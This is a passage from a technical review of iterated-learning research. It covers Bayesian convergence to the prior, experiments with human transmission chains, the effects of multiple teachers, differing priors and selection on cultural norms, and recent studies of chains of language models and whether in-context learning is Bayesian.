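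The experiment had 288 participants in 32 chains of nine. Eight chains started from a rising line, eight from a falling line, eight from a U-shaped curve and eight from random pairings of width and height. Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line. Three ended on a falling line and one had not settled. Even the chains that started from random pairings usually settled on a rising line.

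The chains that started with a rising line kept it, and 20 of the other 24 ended with one too. Those 20 are good evidence that people's expectations can replace what the first learner saw, and the researchers had predicted the direction in advance. They are weaker evidence for the theorem's exact claim that the final shares equal the prior. All eight chains that began with a falling line passed one on for at least one generation, and two still had one after nine people, so the starting point may still have had some influence. The researchers wrote that they would need significantly more data to confirm that the chains had reached the stationary distribution.

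The result also doesn't show whether the learners were sampling or maximising. Sampling learners whose prior strongly favours rising lines would produce a large majority of such lines, but so could maximising learners with a much weaker preference.

### Words that become regular and coins that do not

Reali and Griffiths (2009) looked for a bias that is hard to see in any one person in *The evolution of frequency distributions*. They first taught 30 students made-up words for six objects. Each object appeared ten times, each time with one of two words, in ratios from 10:0 to 5:5. Afterwards, the students chose between the two words ten times for each object.

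On average, they nearly reproduced the proportions they had seen. When the rarer word had appeared 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 times out of ten, they chose it 0.3, 0.9, 1.6, 3.6, 4.7 and 5 times. Only 6 of the 30 stuck to a single word for every object. An experimenter who stopped there would probably conclude that people match frequencies and have no particular preference for regularity.

Reali and Griffiths then ran the same task in ten chains of five people, with each person's choices determining what the next one saw. By the fourth person in every chain, only one of the two words for each object was still in use.

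Drift should cause some loss of variety, because a word that someone happens not to choose is lost permanently. But drift alone would be slower. If people chose words independently in the proportions they had seen, the mixture would shrink by a tenth per generation on average, and about two thirds of it would remain after four people. So people seem to have favoured regularity as well, although this bias was hard to detect in the first experiment.

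To measure the push, Reali and Griffiths treated the proportion in which the two words occur as the hypothesis. They described its prior with a single number, which acts like the number of times the learner has already seen each word. A learner expects one word to dominate if the number is below 1, and a fairly even mixture if it is above 1. The best fit for sampling learners was 0.026, an extreme expectation that one word will dominate. A learner with this prior who sees a word three times in ten would on average put its share at 30%, against 33% for a learner with a flat prior. The prior therefore has little effect on one person's estimate after ten examples, but it still shapes where the chain goes.

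The sampling model assigned a typical probability of 0.41 to people's actual next choices, compared with 0.30 for a model of learners who settle on a single best estimate. This favours sampling, at least for this task, though Reali and Griffiths did not test learners between the two. The chains of people also lost the original mixture faster than the sampling model predicted. With the fitted prior, a little under half of it should have remained after four generations, but none did.

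Reali and Griffiths used coins, which most people assume to be fair, to test whether any chain of this kind drives out variety, whatever its members expect. Another 50 people, again in ten chains of five, watched ten flips and then predicted ten more. The experimenter secretly swapped in two-headed and two-tailed coins so that the first person in each chain saw nine of one outcome and one of the other. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved back towards an even split. The fitted number was 4.38, which indicates that people expected a balance of heads and tails.

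In the tenth chain, the first person predicted ten tails after seeing nine, and the predictions stayed extreme from then on. These people may have concluded that the coin was rigged. A two-part prior fitted all ten chains better, with 95% of its weight on an almost exactly fair coin and 5% on a coin that strongly favours one side. This prior plausibly describes what people believe about coins, although the 5% is based largely on one chain.

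Real languages don't lose variation as completely as these chains did. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* gives the example of the last sound in "cat", which speakers of many kinds of English pronounce in two ways, depending on the surrounding language and the social setting. The word experiment gave people no such context to tie their choice to, so they could only make the naming predictable by dropping a word.

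The amount of information each person receives also affects how chains of people change what they pass on. Kirby describes a later experiment in which each participant redrew an abstract picture made by the one before. The drawings became steadily simpler when people had to work from memory, but not when they could see the original while copying it. This looks like the bottleneck effect of maximising learners. But sampling learners also change more slowly when they get more information, so a short chain can't show whether the extra information changes where the chain ends up or only how fast it gets there.

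None of these experiments tested selection. Participants in the line task waited less after an accurate answer in training, but nobody gained if the next person learned well from them. Each person also had one assigned teacher and could not choose to learn from whoever had done best. Nothing in the tasks corresponded to a generous person growing poor because others were stingy. The chains are therefore close to neutral controls. They show what learning alone can do to a line or a word, but leave open whether a norm would follow people's expectations if those who defied these expectations became rich.

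### From testing the theorem to measuring priors

The line experiment tested whether chains would converge to a prior that psychologists already knew. They did, which supported the earlier proposal to use chains to discover priors that nobody knows. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky thought this would be useful when people cannot or will not describe their own expectations. Using chains also avoids a problem in Reali and Griffiths's first experiment, where quite different priors would have led one person to give nearly the same answers.

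The experiments with lines and coins served as a check on the method, since their chains mostly ended where other evidence about people would predict. But the final answers are draws from the prior only if learners sample from the posterior and the chains run long enough that their starting point no longer matters. If people instead pick the likeliest hypothesis, the final answers show which hypothesis they favour but can greatly exaggerate how strongly they favour it. A chain of such learners could nearly always end in a regular language even if their prior only slightly favoured regularity.

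A measured prior also depends on the task as much as on the people. The word and coin chains were the same length and drew mostly on students at the same university. In both, people saw ten instances with two possible outcomes and then produced ten of their own. They behaved as if one outcome should dominate when the task used words, but as if both should occur about equally often when it used coins.

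## Several teachers, unlike learners and contact with the world

People rarely learn a norm from just one person, but the theorem covers large populations only if each learner has a single teacher. Smith (2009) dropped that condition in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*. His learners still sample from the posterior, but each utterance they hear may come from a different member of the previous generation.

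In his simplest model there are two languages, and speakers produce the other language's utterance 5% of the time. Each learner hears three utterances and favors one language with a prior of 0.6. If all three utterances come from one speaker, 60% of the population ends up with the favored language, as the theorem predicts. If each comes from a randomly chosen speaker and the languages start equally common, 98% end up with it, but if the favored language starts with less than about 45% of the population, the other language takes over.

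### How a majority gains from a wrong assumption

Smith's learners have to pick one language, and they calculate each language's probability as if everyone they heard spoke it. Suppose a learner hears two utterances typical of the first language and one typical of the second. The data contain one error if everyone speaks the first language and two if everyone speaks the second. Errors are rare, so the learner in effect treats the minority utterance as a mistake. The data are 19 times as likely under the first language, although its utterances outnumber the other's only two to one.

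The more common language therefore gains a larger share of learners than its share of the utterances, and the next generation hears even more of it. From an even split, the language with the prior of 0.6 reaches only 51% after one generation, but the advantage compounds. The strength of the prior hardly affects the eventual share. With three utterances and an even start, the favored language reaches 98% with a prior of 0.51 and 99% with a prior of 0.9.

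The effect depends on how clearly behaviour reveals a norm. In the proof's example, the generous norm has a prior of 0.3, and one gift in five is untypical of the giver's norm. Smith's formula gives these long-run shares of generous members if every gift that a learner sees comes from a different, randomly chosen member:

| Gifts each learner sees | 90% generous at the start | 10% generous at the start |
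|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 92% | 2% |

When learners see three or five gifts, the group ends up stingier than the learners' prior, whatever its starting mix. When they see ten, generosity takes over if it starts above a tipping point of 68%, even though the prior favours stinginess. More data thus strengthens the majority, whereas in Kirby and colleagues' simulations of maximising learners, less data exaggerated the prior.

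Smith found a similar threshold with 27 languages for three meanings. One language came to dominate only if learners heard about six or more examples, and which one did depended on the starting frequencies. Some languages with a high or moderate prior ended up rarer than those with the lowest, so ranking the learners' preferences by how common each language was in the population would give the wrong order.

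Having several teachers has a similar effect when learners estimate a quantity instead of choosing between languages. *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* (2015) models learners acquiring a pronunciation that can vary continuously. The population keeps an amount of variation that reflects the prior when learners have one teacher and many examples, but the variation disappears when they have two or more teachers.

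### Can better-informed learners restore the theorem?

Smith suspected that the prior might regain its influence if learners understood that their data could come from people with different languages. Burkett and Griffiths (2010), in *Iterated Learning of Multiple Languages from Multiple Teachers*, confirmed this for learners who can acquire several languages at once. If these learners expect strongly enough that several languages are in use, the outcome again reflects their biases, as it does in a chain with single teachers. The theorem therefore fails because learners misjudge where their data come from, not because they have several teachers. In the donor game, newcomers read the advice of six survivors, so the results may depend a good deal on whether a model treats that advice as six separate opinions or as evidence of one shared norm.

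Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, reached the same conclusion with small groups in which every learner sees the pooled output of the previous generation. Maximising learners with the same prior and the same data all pick the same hypothesis, unless there is a tie, so two teachers are equivalent to one who provides twice as much data. Sampling learners often pick different hypotheses, and the pooled data then come from a mixture of hypotheses, which no learner considers as a possible source. With just two learners per generation, the hypotheses' long-run shares no longer matched the prior, and they stayed close to it only if the prior was weak and the hypotheses made similar predictions.

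Ferdinand and Zuidema concluded that convergence to the prior is the exception, because it requires learners who know every possible source of their data, calculate the posterior perfectly and sample from it. They also concluded that a learner's bias includes more than its prior, since what it expects people to do under each norm can influence the outcome just as much.

A mistaken assumption can distort a chain even if each learner has one teacher. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) describes twelve jurors who vote in turn, each able to see the previous vote. Every juror gives the plaintiff's case a prior probability of 0.6 and treats the previous vote as separate evidence that is right 90% of the time. But they all sat through the same trial, so the previous vote adds no new evidence. Each juror therefore has too little confidence in their own judgement, which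 makes the jury as a whole overconfident. By the twelfth juror, the probability of a vote for the plaintiff has risen from 60% to 67%, where it stays. All twelve vote the same way about 35% of the time, compared with 0.2% if they voted independently.

### Learners with different priors

The theorem also assumes that all learners share a prior. If they don't, a chain can settle away from the average of what they would do separately. Navarro and colleagues simulated chains in which each learner hears ten sentences, some of which follow a grammatical rule, and then produces ten more. Half of the learners had a strong bias against the rule and on their own would follow it 9% of the time. The other half had a weak bias towards it and on their own would follow it 67% of the time. Mixed chains settled at 27%, below the average of 38%.

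The reason is that the two kinds of learner yield to evidence to different degrees. The strong bias is equivalent to having already heard 11 sentences, and the weak one to having heard 3. After ten real sentences, the prior still has a weight of 11/21, or 52%, in the first learner's estimate, but only 3/13, or 23%, in the second's. The chain settles where the two pulls balance:

(0.52 × 9% + 0.23 × 67%) / (0.52 + 0.23) = 27%

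Learners with the weak bias follow the rule 36% of the time in the mixed chain, far below the 67% they would reach among themselves. Those with the strong bias shift less, from 9% among themselves to 17.5% in the mixed chain. An experimenter who inferred either group's prior from its behaviour in the mixed chain would be wrong, and much more so for the group with the weak bias.

A small minority of strongly biased learners can be enough to make a rule common. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no preference and 5% had an extreme bias towards the rule. Learners followed the rule almost 80% of the time, even though their priors for it averaged about 52%. When learners maximised instead of sampling, adoption was almost complete after a hundred learners.

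Navarro and colleagues also tested this with people. Before Australia's 2016 election, they asked 196 Americans and 124 Australians to pick the next prime minister from four names, after a knowledgeable but slightly drunk friend had recommended one of them. Most of the Americans (60%) followed the friend's advice. The Australians mostly chose Malcolm Turnbull, whatever the friend said. The researchers then simulated chains by treating one person's answer as the next person's advice. In chains of Americans alone, the most common answer was Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister. Turnbull became the most common answer when only 10% to 20% of the people in a chain were Australian.

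The experiment shows that the answers in a mixed chain are weak evidence of what the more flexible members believed beforehand. It doesn't show that stubborn people mislead the rest, because deferring to people who know more is sensible, as the researchers acknowledge. Strong biases also don't always shift the average. Ferdinand and Zuidema had found that mixed groups of sampling learners end up at the average of what each kind would reach separately. Navarro and colleagues attribute this to the learners' equally strong biases, which balanced each other. The average shifts when the strongest biases lie mostly on one side.

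### When the messages depend on the world

In the original proof, learners may see the objects or events that people are talking about, but these tell them nothing about which language is likelier. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, drop this assumption. A learner who sees that animals come in two clearly different kinds may expect a language with two words for them before hearing anyone speak. Each learner then starts from P(h | x), the probability of a language h given the events x, instead of from the bare prior P(h). Perfors and Navarro show that the long-run share of each language is approximately

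π(h) = Σ_x P(h | x) × Q(x)

Q(x) is how often the events x actually occur. The approximation requires each learner to see a representative sample of the world. The result is an average posterior, so it depends on the prior and the world but not on the first learner's language.

The simplest case is a world that looks the same to everyone. Suppose learners believe that generous groups live amid plenty with probability 0.8 and stingy groups with probability 0.3, and the generous norm again has a prior of 0.3. If every learner sees plenty, the probability of the generous norm is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.21), or 53%, before anyone has made a gift. If every learner sees scarcity, it is 11%. Chains of sampling learners converge to these figures instead of to 30%. Two societies with the same prior could therefore differ widely in how often they hold the generous norm because of their surroundings.

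Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with 36 squares that differed in size and shade of grey. In one condition the squares clustered into small and large, in another they clustered into dark and light, and in a third both size and shade varied evenly. The first person in each chain learned a random made-up word for every square. Each person then trained on half of the squares and named all 36 for the next person.

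After 20 people, the words mostly separated small from large squares in the first condition and dark from light ones in the second. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the words in these conditions scored about 0.70 for the expected division and below 0.10 for the other. With evenly varying squares, neither score was much above chance. The evidence is thin because there were only two chains per condition, although all of them went in the predicted direction. The experiment also didn't test whether the world can overturn an established language, because no chain started with words that divided the squares the wrong way. The journal version, *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* (2014), reaches the same conclusion.

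### When a chain gains knowledge

In Perfors and Navarro's formula, the x in P(h | x) is what a single learner sees. Each learner in the chain observes the world but starts from the same prior, so the chain never reflects much more of the world than one learner has seen. Knowledge can build up only if learners pass on what they have concluded and how sure they are of it.

In the ideal case, each learner passes on its full posterior, and the next learner uses that as its prior. The chain then learns as much as one person who had seen all the evidence. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* examines chains in which the size of the message is limited. Learners estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, whose true values are 70%, 20% and 10%. Each learner sees one new outcome, updates its belief and passes on a compressed version of it. The limit is measured in bits, where one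 bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

With less than about 7 bits, later generations did worse than the first. When no information gets through, the next learner receives a default belief equivalent to having seen each outcome three times. This is worse than starting with an open mind, because the learner needs many real observations to outweigh the nine imaginary ones. With roughly 7.5 to 10 bits, many chains got worse for a few generations, recovered and then levelled off, because some of the beliefs they needed for further progress rarely survived the compression. Above 10 bits, chains improved almost as steadily as with perfect communication. The thresholds depend on the task, but a small improvement in communication can determine whether a chain gains knowledge or stalls.

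The researchers also proved a bound on how often any such chain can identify the truth. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely possibilities, so identifying the true one takes 10 bits. If the learners' starting knowledge and all their observations together provide only 4 bits about it, the chain must fail at least half the time, however well its members communicate. The same holds if the messages carry only 4 bits in total, however much the learners observe.

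People can come close to the ideal. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an experiment in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next. The chains improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. Unlike people in the line and word experiments, these players could check the messages by playing the game.

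### Keeping the original norm

Even without outside evidence, a chain can keep its first norm if each learner sees slightly more data than the last. The amount Chazelle and Wang require depends heavily on how easy the norms are to tell apart. In the proof's example, their formula gives 47 gifts for the first learner. If generous members made large gifts only 55% of the time and stingy members 45%, it would give about 1,680.

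Learners who estimate a quantity need more data. The amount has to grow roughly in proportion to the learner's position in the chain, so the hundredth learner needs about a hundred times as much as the first. If learners pick their teachers at random, close to logarithmic growth is enough again. *Iterated Learning in Dynamic Social Networks* (Chazelle and Wang, 2019) develops the idea of changing networks further.

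### Which changes let the start matter

Most of these changes alter where a chain ends without making the end depend on the start:

| Change to the theorem's assumptions | What the end reflects | Does the start matter in the long run? |
|---|---|---|
| Several teachers, very large population, learners assume one norm | Prior, amount of data and, above a threshold, the starting majority | Yes, above the threshold |
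| Several teachers, small group, learners assume one norm | Prior, group size and what learners expect under each norm | No |
| Several teachers, learners expect several languages | Prior | No |
| Different priors | Mostly the learners who yield least to evidence | No |
| Teacher's choice mistaken for independent evidence | An exaggerated prior | No |
| Messages that depend on the world | Prior and world | No |
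| Fresh evidence, beliefs passed on almost intact | Increasingly the truth | No |
| Slightly more data for each learner | The first learner's norm | Yes |

The two rows for groups whose learners assume one norm differ because of chance. In an infinitely large population, the shares follow the formula exactly and can never cross the tipping point, but in a group of twelve, a run of unusual choices will eventually carry the group across, and later back. As long as the rules stay the same and any state can lead to any other, a finite group's starting state eventually stops affecting which norm it is likely to have. This may take far more than ten generations, and until then a society can have its norm because of an early majority that arose by luck.

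## What selection does to convergence

In iterated learning as described so far, a teacher's success has no effect on how many pupils they have. In the donor game, whose strategies newcomers read depends on success, so a model of such a society needs to include whom people learn from as well as how they learn.

### An equation with fitness in it

Griffiths and Kalish took a suitable equation from Martin Nowak and colleagues, who had used it in 2001 and 2002 to study how languages spread through a very large population:

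dp_i/dt = Σ_j f_j × q_ij × p_j − φ × p_i

Here p_i is the share of the population that holds hypothesis i, and dp_i/dt is the rate at which that share changes. As in the proof, q_ij is the probability that a pupil ends up with hypothesis i if the teacher holds j. The new term, f_j, is the fitness of people who hold j. In biology, fitness is the average number of offspring. In culture, it determines how likely learners are to choose such people as teachers, as *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, 2013) explains.

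The sum therefore gives the rate at which new holders of hypothesis i appear. Each group of teachers contributes according to its size, its popularity with learners and how often its pupils end up with i. The last term, in which φ is the average fitness of the population, keeps the shares adding up to one.

Selection enters the equation through f and mutation bias through q. If everyone is equally fit, with f = 1, then φ is also 1, and p_i stops changing when

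p_i = Σ_j q_ij × p_j

When learners sample hypotheses from their posterior, the prior is a stationary distribution of iterated learning, but it generally stops being one if fitness differs between hypotheses.

Nowak and colleagues had studied selection. In their models, people were fitter if they could communicate well with the rest of the population, but all languages were equally far apart, so learners had no bias towards any of them. Griffiths and Kalish instead gave learners a bias and made everyone equally fit.

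Xu and colleagues tested the equal-fitness case on people, using words for colours. Languages with few colour words divide up the colours in similar ways. Those with three words, for example, usually have one each for light, dark and reddish colours. Some researchers attribute such patterns to the need to communicate, others to how people see and learn colours. The experiment had 30 chains of 13 people. Each person saw some colours with made-up names and then named all 330 colours. The next person's examples came from those answers. Nobody chose a teacher or had to communicate, but the chains still moved from arbitrary divisions towards those that a survey had found in 110 non-industrial societies. So learning alone can produce the patterns, though communication may also have contributed in real languages.

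### The same prior and the same selection, with different results

The proof's two norms show what happens when both forces act. The generous norm again has a prior of 0.3. If learners copy a generous member w times as often as a stingy one, the next generation's share of generous members is

new p = (w × p × q_GG + (1 − p) × q_GS) / (w × p + 1 − p)

Here q_GG is the probability that a generous teacher has a generous pupil, and q_GS is the probability that a stingy teacher has a generous pupil. The shares settle at the same values as in Nowak's equation.

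Suppose that 30% of members are generous and that learners copy them twice as often as they copy stingy members. Generous members then teach 0.6 / 1.3, or 46%, of the next generation. If each learner sees one gift, the probability of becoming generous is 0.525 for a generous member's pupil (q_GG) and 0.204 for a stingy member's pupil (q_GS), so 35% of the next generation is generous. The generous share rises for a few more generations and settles at 38%. At that point generous members teach more than half of all pupils, but nearly half of those pupils become stingy.

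If the probabilities are instead 0.93 and 0.03, roughly what the proof's learners would reach if they saw seven or eight gifts each, the long-run share of generous members without selection is still 30%. But if learners copy generous members twice as often, the share is 86%. With the same prior and the same selection, generous members are therefore a minority when fidelity is low and a large majority when it is high.

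| How often learners copy a generous member, compared with a stingy one | Long-run generous share, fidelity 0.525 | Long-run generous share, fidelity 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 25% | 6% |
| Equally often | 30% | 30% |
| 1.1 times as often | 31% | 51% |
| 1.5 times as often | 35% | 80% |
| Twice as often | 38% | 86% |
| Five times as often | 46% | 91% |
| Only generous members have pupils | 52% | 93% |

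When fidelity is high, a 10% advantage in being copied raises the generous share from 30% to 51%, which is more than a fivefold advantage does when fidelity is low. The last row shows the maximum, since the share of generous pupils can't exceed the fidelity of the generous norm even if every teacher is generous.

If stingy teachers never had generous pupils, a twofold advantage would hold the generous share at 86% with high fidelity but only 5% with low fidelity. Most generosity in the low-fidelity society therefore depends on pupils who become generous by misjudging a stingy teacher. Selection can accumulate little generosity there because each generation loses so much of what it gained.

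High fidelity makes a chain change slowly when there is no selection, but selection can speed it up. If everyone is stingy at first, 20% are generous after ten generations without selection, compared with 83% when generous agents have a twofold advantage. Ten generations can therefore be too few for a chain to reach its prior without selection, but enough for selection to move it a long way.

As in Mesoudi's simulations, we can't tell from the outcome alone which force produced it. Learners with a prior of 0.38 and no selection would also end up 38% generous. Blythe's *Neutral Evolution* (2011) discusses the same difficulty for language change. Population geneticists can measure rates of reproduction and mutation separately, but researchers can't directly observe the corresponding rates in a historical culture. An experimenter can measure them more directly, for example by giving learners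 a known norm and counting how many adopt it.

### When generosity pays only in company

The advantage of generous members was fixed in these calculations, but in a society it usually depends on what others do. Someone who gives to people with a good reputation loses resources if few others do the same, and may gain if most do. In Nowak's equation, f_j can depend on the shares of all the hypotheses, so the equation can include this effect.

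Suppose, for example, that learners copy generous members half as often as stingy ones when hardly anyone is generous, and twice as often when nearly everyone is. Let this ratio, w, rise linearly with the generous share of the population, p, so that w = 0.5 + 1.5p. Learners are then equally likely to copy a generous member or a stingy one when a third of the population is generous.

A population of high-fidelity learners can settle at either 7% or 85% generous, with a threshold at 35%. Below the threshold, generous members attract too few pupils to maintain their share, and the smaller share makes generosity even less advantageous in the next generation. Above it, generosity becomes more advantageous as generous members become more common. The threshold is slightly higher than one third because learning itself moves the population towards 30%.

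Small differences at the start can therefore become large. In a population large enough that chance has no effect, a starting share of three in twelve falls to 9% after ten generations, while a starting share of five in twelve rises to 71%. If twelve founders each draw their norm from the prior of 0.3, the chance that at least five are generous is 28%, so two runs with identical learners and rules could easily start on opposite sides of the threshold. In groups this small, chance would also affect every later generation.

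With one gift per learner, fidelity is too low for there to be a threshold, and under the same fitness rule the share settles at 29% wherever it starts. So many learners switch norms that neither generosity nor stinginess can keep a large majority.

The prior can matter a great deal even under selection. If the generous norm has a prior of 0.6 instead of 0.3 and the gifts overlap as much as before, the stingy resting point disappears, and the population ends at 92% generous even if everyone starts stingy. Two kinds of learner in the same game could end up near 7% and 92%, a gap far wider than the one between their priors. Neither selection nor the difference in priors would produce that gap alone.

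A threshold does not prove that payoffs matter, either. Smith's populations had one because learners with several teachers assumed that everyone spoke the same language. Blythe would generally call this selection too, because he uses the term when the chance of using a variant is not proportional to how common it is. Under the narrower definition used here, those populations had no selection, because nobody's success affected who taught.

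### Arrowheads that people find natural

People who can't choose their teachers can still improve what they inherit by trying it out. *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* (Thompson and Griffiths, 2021) tested whether such improvement overcomes bias. In the Thompson and Griffiths experiment, 1,000 people designed arrowheads for a virtual hunt by adjusting the width and length, each between 50 and 150 pixels. Each person saw the previous person's arrowhead for three seconds, rebuilt it from memory and tried out four variations, receiving a score after each one. Each person then submitted a final design, which determined their bonus and was passed to the next person.

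The hunt had four versions, each with 25 chains of ten people. The score fell smoothly with distance from a single best design, which differed between versions. Another 250 people, also in chains of ten, only copied arrowheads from memory. Following the theorem, the researchers treated the average of these copies, about 103 pixels wide and 108 long, as the average of people's prior.

People averaged 950 points out of 1,000 when the best arrowhead was 115 pixels in both directions, close to what they found natural, and 856 when it was 75 pixels in both directions. They averaged 934 and 883 in the other two versions. Scores did not rise significantly after the third generation, so the shortfall was probably not just due to too few generations.

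In the model that Thompson and Griffiths had worked out beforehand, each generation pulls the design in two directions. Memory shifts it some fraction λ of the way towards the prior average, μ, and trial and error shifts it some fraction k of the way towards the best design, θ*. The chain settles, on average, where the two shifts cancel:

resting point = μ + k / (k + λ) × (θ* − μ)

The chain would reach the best design if people remembered perfectly (λ = 0), and would settle at the prior average, as in the theorem, if they never tested anything (k = 0). The arrowheads ended about a third of the way from the prior average to the best design, so memory pulled them toward the prior average about twice as strongly as testing pulled them toward the best design.

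The result shows that feedback from the world can fail to overcome a bias, even when each person has an incentive to do well and performance has only one peak. Still, people in all four versions did better than they would have with the designs from the copying chains, so the result doesn't show that the bias prevented progress. Participants could test only four designs, each within 30 pixels of the one they had rebuilt, and more testing would presumably have brought them closer to the best design. Thompson and Griffiths left open whether letting people choose among several teachers would weaken or strengthen the effect of bias.

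### Choosing whom to learn from

In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) asked 3,450 people to put six images into a hidden order. Participants could compare two images at a time, and the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Participants earned more if they needed fewer comparisons.

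The experiment had 20 populations, each with 12 generations of 15 people. The first generation worked alone. Later participants each saw eight members of the previous generation and chose up to three to learn from. They could see those members' scores in half of the populations. Each population with visible scores shared its first generation with one where scores were hidden, so differences between the two could not come from the first generation.

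The two most common methods by far were selection sort and gnome sort. Selection sort goes through the same 15 comparisons every time and always succeeds. In gnome sort, the next comparison depends on whether the last pair swapped. It sometimes needs only five comparisons, but it is harder to describe and learn. In the first generation, 26 of 150 people used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort.

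From this nearly even start, selection sort came to dominate nine of the ten populations with hidden scores by the last four generations. Where people could see scores, gnome sort dominated eight of ten populations, and more than half of all participants used it by the end. Average performance over the last four generations was 0.51 with visible scores and 0.43 with hidden ones, where 1 is the theoretical maximum.

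The populations with hidden scores are close to a neutral control, although people could still improve by practising. These populations ended with the method that was easier to pass on, even though it was less efficient. When scores were visible, more people learned from users of gnome sort, which made up for the fact that people copied it less accurately. The comparison is strong evidence for an effect of selection, because nothing else differed systematically between the two conditions. Extra practice can't easily explain the result, because people who worked alone for as many trials as four generations combined still did worse than participants who could choose successful teachers.

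Thompson and colleagues also found that 65% of the people who learned from a high performer did not become high performers themselves. The gnome sort method must have been passed on more reliably, since more than half of the participants eventually used it. People learned mostly from demonstrations and less from written descriptions.

Even with strong selection, some solutions may be too hard to keep. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports an experiment in which none of 195 people in the first generation discovered the best strategy, but people could learn it and pass it on once it had been discovered. In pilot experiments, strategies with long, exact sequences of actions were too complex for participants to learn and pass on. A strategy that people are unlikely to invent can therefore survive, provided that learners can reproduce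 it.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a less favourable case, in which an algorithm gave people an accurate solution that went against their biases, and they soon lost it as they passed it on to one another. This was expected from earlier mathematical work by Griffiths and colleagues, in which a population loses a better solution if bias opposes it and transmission is at least moderately noisy.

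The effect of selection also depends on what learners copy from successful people. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* compares three copying rules in a simulation. Learners accumulated the most complex culture when they picked the most effective traits from the whole previous generation. They did less well when they copied everything from the most knowledgeable person, because they copied that person's poor traits along with the good ones. They did worst when they copied a random person. A newcomer who reads a rich player's complete strategy is closer to the second case, and may copy habits that had nothing to do with the player's wealth.

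Payoffs must also be informative. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* notes that improvement is slower when payoffs are noisy or delayed. In the sorting task, a person's score depended mainly on their own method. In the donor game, a player's wealth also depends on the generosity of the partners it happens to meet, so a player with a good strategy may still earn little.

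### Passing on theories as well as examples

Learners can pass on their beliefs more faithfully by explaining them instead of only acting on them. In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) studied this in chains whose members also received evidence from the world. In a cultural ratchet, each generation keeps the gains of the last and adds to them.

In one version, people learned how one quantity depends on another from a mix of real examples and ones the previous person had produced, without knowing which were which. By the end of the chain, they did no better than someone who had seen only the real examples. In another version, people received the previous person's theory of the relation, and the chains eventually reached the correct relation. The mathematical analysis showed the same difference between passing on examples and passing on a full posterior.

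From this, Beppu and Griffiths concluded that observing what others do is not enough for knowledge to accumulate. Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, objects that this can't be true in general. If knowledge could accumulate only after people were able to communicate how plausible they find different hypotheses, it would be hard to explain how they acquired that ability. Bryson also points out that knowledge had accumulated in Kirby's simulations, on which the design was based, even though the agents had no beliefs or intentions. The objection seems right about the general claim, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that examples mixed in with other evidence did not help.

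Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, studied what happens when people pass on more than examples but less than their complete beliefs. They asked 927 people to work out which of eight blocks belonged to a category. Each person saw a machine test two, four or six of the blocks, and received the previous person's verdict on all eight, but not how sure that person was. People later in the chains generally made fewer errors than those at the start. However, the verdicts did not ensure that people would eventually find the truth, because the improvement soon levelled off, especially when the rule was difficult and people saw few tests.

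These chains improved without selection, since every person had one assigned teacher, but the learners did have fresh evidence about the world. Selection also brings in outside information, about who did well, but it can only spread norms that learners already hold or come up with. If learners could pass on the reasons for a norm along with the norm itself, more pupils might keep it, and the same payoff advantage would then spread it further.

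## Chains of language models from 2023 on

The theorem assumes that all learners share a prior. No group of people meets this condition exactly, but an experimenter can meet it by calling one language model repeatedly with the same instructions. Each call's output becomes the next call's input. Only the text changes along the chain, because the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed and no call has any memory of earlier ones. Some chains instead retrain each generation on the previous one's output. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, two models went through ten such rounds, and their sentences became more systematically structured and then less so, unless a filter kept the passages that conveyed their content best.

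Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran chains of language models with fixed weights in 2023. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports that these chains showed biases like those of people, for example towards gender stereotypes and information about threats. Several larger studies followed in 2024, but they used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and other models that newer ones have since replaced, so their numbers don't describe current models.

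### Reading a prompt as Bayesian inference

A language model learns to predict text from many kinds of documents. To predict how a document continues, it has to infer from the words so far what kind of document it is. The best possible prediction averages the predictions for each kind, weighted by that kind's posterior probability. A model that predicts well should therefore behave roughly as if it applied Bayes' rule to its prompt, at least for text that resembles its training data.

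*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that models trained on mixtures of tasks made predictions matching those of ideal Bayesian learners. Some models behaved as if their prior covered only the tasks seen in training, others as if it covered the whole range those tasks came from. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar pattern in general-purpose models that read long sequences from a hidden random process. Their predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off, as if they had worked out the process. This result measures the models' accuracy and doesn't show how they made their predictions. Most prompts in the 2024 chains were also far shorter.

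Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a learner gives the next coin flip a 60% chance of heads, and an experimenter then feeds it flips drawn from its own forecasts. The forecasts may rise in one run and fall in another, but their average across runs must stay at 60%. The models violated this property, and the researchers concluded that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian.

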